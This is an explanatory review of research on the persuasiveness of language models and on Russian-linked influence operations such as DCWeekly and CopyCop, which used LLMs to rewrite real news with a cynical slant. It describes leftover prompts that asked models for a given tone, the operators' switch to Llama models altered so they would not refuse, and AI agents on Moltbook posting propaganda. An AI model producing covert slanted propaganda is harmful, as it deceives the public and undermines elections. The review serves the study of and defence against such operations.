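Two other experiments compared language models with people and looked more closely at the persuaders' choice of words, but their results conflict. Such comparisons have given mixed results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation between studies to differences in context.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent with a human persuader.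 When the assigned answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7 per cent of the time with Claude and 35.4 per cent with a human.

The team then counted three kinds of words in the chats. "Maximizers" such as "completely" and "totally" put a statement at the extreme end of a scale, "boosters" such as "deeply" strengthen it less, and "hedges" such as "maybe" weaken it. Claude used more maximizers than people did, and persuaders who used more of them were more successful. Boosters and hedges made no clear difference. People also complied more when a persuader's wording was more positive, but this could not explain Claude's advantage because its wording was about as positive as the human persuaders'.

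Maximizers are similar to the "absolutely" in "absolutely shameful". If they caused the compliance, that would be evidence that loaded language persuades. However, the persuaders chose their own words, and having a strong case may lead someone both to write "definitely" and to win the argument. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

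*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found no such role for emphasis. The study covered nearly 19,000 conversations and included the newer models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. On political issues, the models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters, several of them world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The models used fewer maximizers and boosters than the people did, but also fewer hedges. Adjusting for all three kinds of word did not reduce the models' advantage.

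The two results may differ because the tasks did. On a quiz question, "it's definitely the second one" is useful evidence if the speaker seems to know the answer. Certainty counts for less, and reasons for more, when the topic is a person's opinion of a tax policy, because there is no right answer for the speaker to know. This explanation is speculative. The second study still deserves more weight here because it is larger, uses newer models and concerns politics, where propaganda usually operates.

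The number of claims was again the better explanation. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, it accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far they moved opinion. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for it, the models had no clear advantage. When the team made some models write at roughly human length and speed, checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and these models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Shorter messages contain less of everything, including charged words, so this result doesn't show that having fewer claims made the difference. But in a direct comparison, the number of claims was more closely linked to persuasion than the word count was.

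Participants' suspicion that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. In conversation, a calm falsehood supported by many claims may therefore be more dangerous than an angry one.

When the team contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

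### Opinions and actions

Propagandists want people to act as well as change their opinions, and charged language might be better at getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations dense with information were less effective at moving people to political action, and in which effects on attitudes could be unrelated to effects on behaviour. These findings are consistent with emotion playing a role in prompting action, but they don't show that it does.

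Their own test of behaviour gave participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but donors also rated it above the fundraisers for stirring their emotions. The test does not settle whether facts or emotion raised donations, because donors rated Claude higher on all the other items too, from identity to information, and may have given higher ratings to whoever had convinced them.

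### Changing the emotion and keeping the argument

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) came closest to testing emotional wording by itself. Chen and Eger collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. Each pair had one emotional and one plain argument for the same side of an issue. GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the plain one to be more emotional, with instructions to keep the meaning.

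Five people said which argument in each pair they found more convincing, and did the same for the pairs with rewritten versions. If the emotional argument beat its plain rival but the calmer version lost to the same rival, the emotion had apparently helped. Chen and Eger avoided showing people two versions of the same argument side by side, because people might then answer according to their views on whether emotion belongs in an argument.

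Changing the emotion left the ranking as it was in 54 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the collection. The remaining cases went in different directions:

| Source of the arguments | Effect of more emotion on convincingness |
|---|---|
| British and German parliamentary debates | Helped more often than it hurt, by 8 percentage points on average |
| English online debating portal | Helped and hurt about equally often (18% each) |
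| German arguments written for research | Hurt more often than it helped (30% against 14%) |

Chen and Eger suggest that the German research arguments were on topics that call for factual evidence, where emotion is a distraction. Emotion seems to have helped a little in the parliamentary speeches, which are the closest of these texts to propaganda. In the headline experiments, emotional wording lowered belief, but participants were judging whether an event had happened, while readers of an argument mostly judge whether they approve of something. Both findings can be true if charged words make factual claims less believable and opinions slightly more attractive.

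One weakness of the test is that some rewrites changed more than the emotion. Other people rated how well the rewrites preserved the content and gave them 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in detail. A single added detail, rather than the emotion, might have made an argument more convincing.

The second weakness is in the scoring. People sometimes change their minds when they judge the same pair twice, and the method counts such changes as effects of emotion. If the emotional argument started out ahead, a random change after GPT-4o tones it down can only lower its standing, which is scored as evidence that emotion had helped. If it started out behind, a random change can only raise its standing, which is scored as evidence that emotion had hurt. So if the emotional arguments usually started out ahead in the parliamentary speeches and behind in the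 research arguments, chance alone would produce some of the pattern in the table. Asking people to judge a few unchanged pairs twice would show how much.

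## Influence operations that rewrite real news with language models

Laboratory tests show that chat models will slant a text on request. Researchers know that propagandists have made such requests because some accidentally left the model's remarks about the requested tone in the published articles. The best-documented cases are DCWeekly, a fake American news site, and CopyCop, a larger network linked to it. Both used language models to rewrite articles from real outlets.

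### DCWeekly before and after the switch

DCWeekly posed as an American news outlet and published its articles under the names of invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Its main purpose seems to have been to make invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, look like respectable news. It published more than a dozen of these among thousands of ordinary news articles taken from other sites.

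Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September it copied stories word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and sometimes replaced the source's name with its own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still often matched stories that other outlets had published the same day. Many of these stories now came from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day of the new wording carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

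A few later articles contained model-generated comments about the rewriting task. Some comments described the tone as critical of American support for Ukraine, or "cynical" about the US government and NATO. Others included a score for the source article's importance, so the operators apparently used the model to choose stories as well as to rewrite them.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months earlier in the year. Wack and colleagues used those months as the baseline because output had fallen in the two months before the switch, and using that quieter period would have exaggerated the increase. They also fitted separate trends before and after the switch, a method called regression discontinuity analysis, and found a significant jump between them.

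A before-and-after comparison like this can show that output changed, and roughly when. A sudden jump also makes gradual causes, such as a slowly growing budget, less likely. But the comparison can't separate the language model's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time, and DCWeekly also changed its sources that month. The operators may also have hired staff or automated their publishing, and they could have spent the two quiet months preparing a wider reorganisation. Wack and colleagues accept that they can't rule these causes out.

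Rewriting an article also takes more steps than copying it, so rewriting alone does not easily explain the higher output, though automatic selection and posting might. Data from a similar site that adopted the new sources but kept copying articles would have made the comparison much stronger.

The clearer benefit of rewriting was a wider choice of sources. When DCWeekly copied its articles, it needed outlets that already had the slant it wanted. With a language model, it could take a story from a mainstream outlet and add the desired "antipathy and cynicism" that, according to Wack and colleagues, such outlets lacked.

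The subjects changed as well. A program estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each of four descriptions fitted the articles from June and October 2023:

| Description | June (copied) | October (rewritten) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The war in Gaza began in October 2023, but the increase in coverage of guns and crime remained after Wack and colleagues adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The change of sources could explain the increase even if the operators didn't choose to cover those topics more, since Fox News runs many crime stories.

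Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered more varied topics, which they measured by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that a program assigns to topic i. With natural logarithms, an article on a single topic scores 0 and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, a 55 per cent increase, though the paper calls it almost a doubling. A bigger problem is that the average measures how mixed each article is, not how varied the site's coverage is. A site that ran 28 articles, each on a different single topic, would score 0. The longer list of source outlets is better evidence that coverage broadened.

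To test persuasion, the team surveyed 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods made readers much more likely to agree with the main point. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found the website about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

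The survey is good evidence that machine rewriting did not ruin the articles, but weaker evidence that the two sets were equally persuasive. Ten articles are a small sample of each period, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. The sets also covered different events, and the copied articles came from outlets that were already heavily slanted, so the survey compared slanted writing by people with slanted writing by a machine. To measure the effect of the added tone, researchers would have to show some readers the original Fox News article and others DCWeekly's version.

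### CopyCop and its leftover instructions

The name CopyCop comes from *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), by Recorded Future, a security company that sells information about online threats and so has a commercial interest in finding them. The company identified twelve websites that posed as news outlets in the United States, Britain and France and had technical links to DCWeekly. By March 2024 the twelve sites had published over 19,000 articles, not counting DCWeekly's own. They appeared to post automatically every hour.

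More than 90 articles on one British-themed site still contained the same instruction for the model to take a conservative stance against the French government's policies. All of them drew on the French-language outlets La Croix and TV5Monde. A leftover note on another article describes a "cynical" tone towards the American government, NATO and large companies, and lists the politicians whom the text presents favourably.

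Such notes are strong evidence of what the operators wanted, but they may not be typical, because they survive only where nobody deleted them. Not every note mentioned a slant. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a story about supposedly leaked plans for a Russian attack on Ukraine, in which the model's note described the tone as "objective and factual". That tone may have suited the operators, since readers in the headline experiments believed false claims more when the wording was plain.

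Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the CopyCop network kept growing after it was exposed. It registered 120 new websites, nearly all within three days of the first report on it. The new sites had over 1,000 invented journalists and published rewritten articles within 24 hours of the originals. In one case, the network turned a story from *The Epoch Times* into two articles with different headlines and text.

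Few people seem to have read the 19,000 machine-written articles. As of early June 2024, they had received little or no amplification on social media, and Recorded Future expected them to affect the American election less than the network's targeted stories, most of which were probably written by people.

The network had added about 300 websites in 2025 by September. Of 35 aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news. Recorded Future thinks that these articles make a site look established before the operators use it for a false story. If so, the rewritten news mainly serves to disguise the sites, and the operators may care less about its slant than about its quantity.

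### The network's own models

In 2024, traces in the articles suggested that the network was using OpenAI's models. A year later, Recorded Future concluded that it was probably running its own copies of Meta's downloadable Llama 3 model, which other developers had altered so that it would not refuse requests. Recorded Future considers John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, the likely operator. He had complained at a public meeting that Western models were biased against Russian views. He also mentioned an "uncensored" Llama, and in a television interview he showed code that runs models locally.

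This evidence is consistent, but the exact version of Llama is a guess based partly on a model's output about when its training data ended, and such output is often wrong. Some articles included replies in which the model had misunderstood the task or asked for more information. Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals also makes it worse at following instructions.

Recorded Future says that Clemson University, Microsoft, the French agency VIGINUM, the EU's diplomatic service and others broadly support its account of the network's aims, targets and infrastructure, and of Dougan's part in it. *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury linked Dougan to Russian military intelligence, the GRU, which reportedly paid for the servers that ran his models. In 2024 Dougan said that he owned the new sites but denied that they belonged to a Russian operation.

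Most of the counts of articles and websites come from Recorded Future itself. The leftover notes are better supported, because the Clemson researchers independently documented very similar ones on DCWeekly.

In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, reports for the German newsroom CORRECTIV that the data confirm that a Moscow think tank called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed him. (Storm-1516 is another name for CopyCop.) The leak also includes a simulation of a program that Dougan developed to distribute disinformation articles in bulk using AI, according to Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*. CORRECTIV checked samples of the data against other records, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the leak.

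The network was still active in 2026. Hock reports that it tried to stir up emotions before two German state elections. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* describes three fake videos about an Armenian data centre in June and July, the last of which had over 1.6 million views. These videos made fabricated claims rather than rewriting news, so they do not show how much rewriting the network still did. Dougan seems to have lost standing. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, uses the leaked messages to portray him as short of money and largely forgotten by his Russian contacts.

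### Counting the words that the rewriting added

The research on DCWeekly and CopyCop documents prompts that asked language models to slant articles, but it does not count the loaded words in the results. A model asked for a cynical tone might add charged adjectives, but it might also drop an official's reply, move a criticism to the first paragraph or invent a detail. Models sometimes ignore the request.

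A direct comparison would be feasible. DCWeekly's rewritten articles often kept the pictures and quotations of the originals, which makes the sources easier to find, and Recorded Future has published links to pairs of originals and CopyCop versions. Researchers could draw a random sample of pairs and have several annotators mark the loaded phrases in each text without knowing which came first. Several would be necessary because annotators often disagree. The basic measure would be:

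added charge = loaded phrases per 100 words in the rewrite − loaded phrases per 100 words in the original

If a 400-word original contains two loaded phrases and its 300-word rewrite contains six, the rewriting added 1.5 loaded phrases per 100 words, raising the rate from 0.5 to 2.0. The rate matters because a shorter text could contain fewer loaded phrases in total and still be more heated.

A second group of annotators would check each rewrite for added or missing facts. Rewrites that add loaded words without changing the facts would be the first direct evidence that a real operation has used language models this way.

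The study would also need ordinary paraphrases of the same articles, because any rewriting changes some words. If a model asked only to paraphrase added 0.4 loaded phrases per 100 words, the request for slant would account for about 1.1 of the 1.5 added phrases. Translated articles would need annotators who read both languages well, since a neutral French word can have a charged English equivalent.

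### Propaganda among AI agents

CopyCop's operators chose the sources and the slant, and published the results on sites they controlled. Moltbook is a discussion site whose members are AI agents. People register and instruct the agents, which then post on their own. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label each of 673,127 posts from the site as political or not and as propaganda or not.

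Political propaganda made up 1 per cent of all posts but 42 per cent of political ones. Of the nearly 94,000 agents on the site, ten wrote 24 per cent of the propaganda and fifty wrote 49 per cent. Some repeated almost the same message many times. Other agents mostly didn't join in, and 69 per cent of the comments under the propaganda posts were neither political nor propaganda.

The model's labels agreed fairly well with those of two experts on 800 posts (0.64 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect). The 1 per cent figure is still uncertain because the category is rare. If the model had missed political propaganda in 1 per cent of the remaining posts, the true total would be nearly twice as high. The concentration among a few agents is probably more reliable.

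It is also hard to know how much of this the agents did unprompted. Jose and colleagues warn that one person may control several agents, and that people may pose as agents. The study's labels group emotional appeals, slogans and other techniques, so it gives no separate figure for loaded language. Its results also don't concern rewritten news.

### What propagandists and fact-checkers describe

It is hard to tell from leftover notes why people use these tools. In *Generative Propaganda* (not the DCWeekly study, which has a similar title), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. They spoke to "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, in both places, and to "creators", including political consultants, influencers and advertisers, only in India.

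Most defenders saw few deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images meant to deceive voters), although they had expected them. The Indian creators mainly wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble or damage to their reputations. Many of their images praised a candidate instead of attacking one. The Taiwanese defenders saw deception as one part of a wider effort to make certain messages look more popular than they were.

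People who deceive voters are less likely to agree to an interview, or to admit the deception in one, so the interviews with Indian creators probably understate it. The Taiwanese interviews, which were with defenders, do not have this problem, but defenders can describe only the campaigns they notice. The fieldwork ended in June 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now.

The interviewees described a practice similar to CopyCop's, in which propagandists use AI to reword a message many times so that the copies seem to come from different people and are harder to detect. DCWeekly's operators may likewise have rewritten articles to disguise them as much as to give them a cynical tone. Anyone could trace a copied article by searching for a sentence from it, but Wack and colleagues found no matches when they searched for passages from the rewritten ones.

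### Account bans

Companies that run models on their own servers can close the accounts of people who misuse the models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, lists four covert influence operations among its cases. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced that the company had banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community.

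*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two more operations, which OpenAI shut down in October. The Iranian one used at least seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles with about a dozen real outlets. The Russian one secretly ran a think tank in Latin America, whose employees apparently did not know who they were working for. OpenAI rated their impact at 4 and 5 out of 6, whereas few operations in previous years had scored above 2. The ratings are the company's own and cover only operations it caught, so they cannot show how many it missed.

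OpenAI defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they intend. Because the definition depends on concealment and purpose, the wording of a text is at most a clue. A group like CopyCop would qualify even if every fact in its articles were true, while a columnist who openly asks for an angrier draft would not.

A request to make an article more critical is weak evidence of an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text, and requests for a more critical tone surely belong there too. Investigators have to look at the account's other behaviour, which they can't do when a propagandist runs a downloaded model, as CopyCop apparently does. OpenAI's bans may have encouraged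 CopyCop's switch to a downloaded model, but Dougan's complaints about Western bias would also explain it.

Governments can also act against the people involved. Hock notes that the EU sanctioned Dougan and others in 2025. Like account bans, sanctions do not depend on whether a particular article is accurate.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A few loaded adjectives in an accurate report would almost never meet that test, because the experiments on readers find modest effects on belief and opinion, and the ban requires much more than that.

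Under Article 50, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text must disclose that use if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. This rule does cover an accurate article with a changed tone, because it depends on how the publisher made the text, not on whether the text is true. Under the Act's original timetable, the ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025 and this duty since 2 August 2026.

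The disclosure duty does not apply if someone takes editorial responsibility for the text and either a person has reviewed it or it has gone through editorial control. Most newspapers can meet that condition, even if an editor approves every loaded word, such as "shameful", that the model adds. CopyCop's invented journalists could not take editorial responsibility. The Act covers foreign users whose output reaches the EU, but operators in Moscow are unlikely to add a label because the EU requires one.

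Article 50 also requires model providers to put a machine-readable mark in generated text, which might help to identify articles whose publishers do not disclose their use of AI. It exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the meaning of the user's text. A provider could argue that changing "a rise" to "a shameful rise" falls under this exemption because it adds an evaluation but leaves the descriptive meaning the same. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers more time to add these marks for systems already on the market.

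A publisher who followed every rule would still tell readers only that AI had helped write the article, not which words it had added or that the original report had used calmer language.
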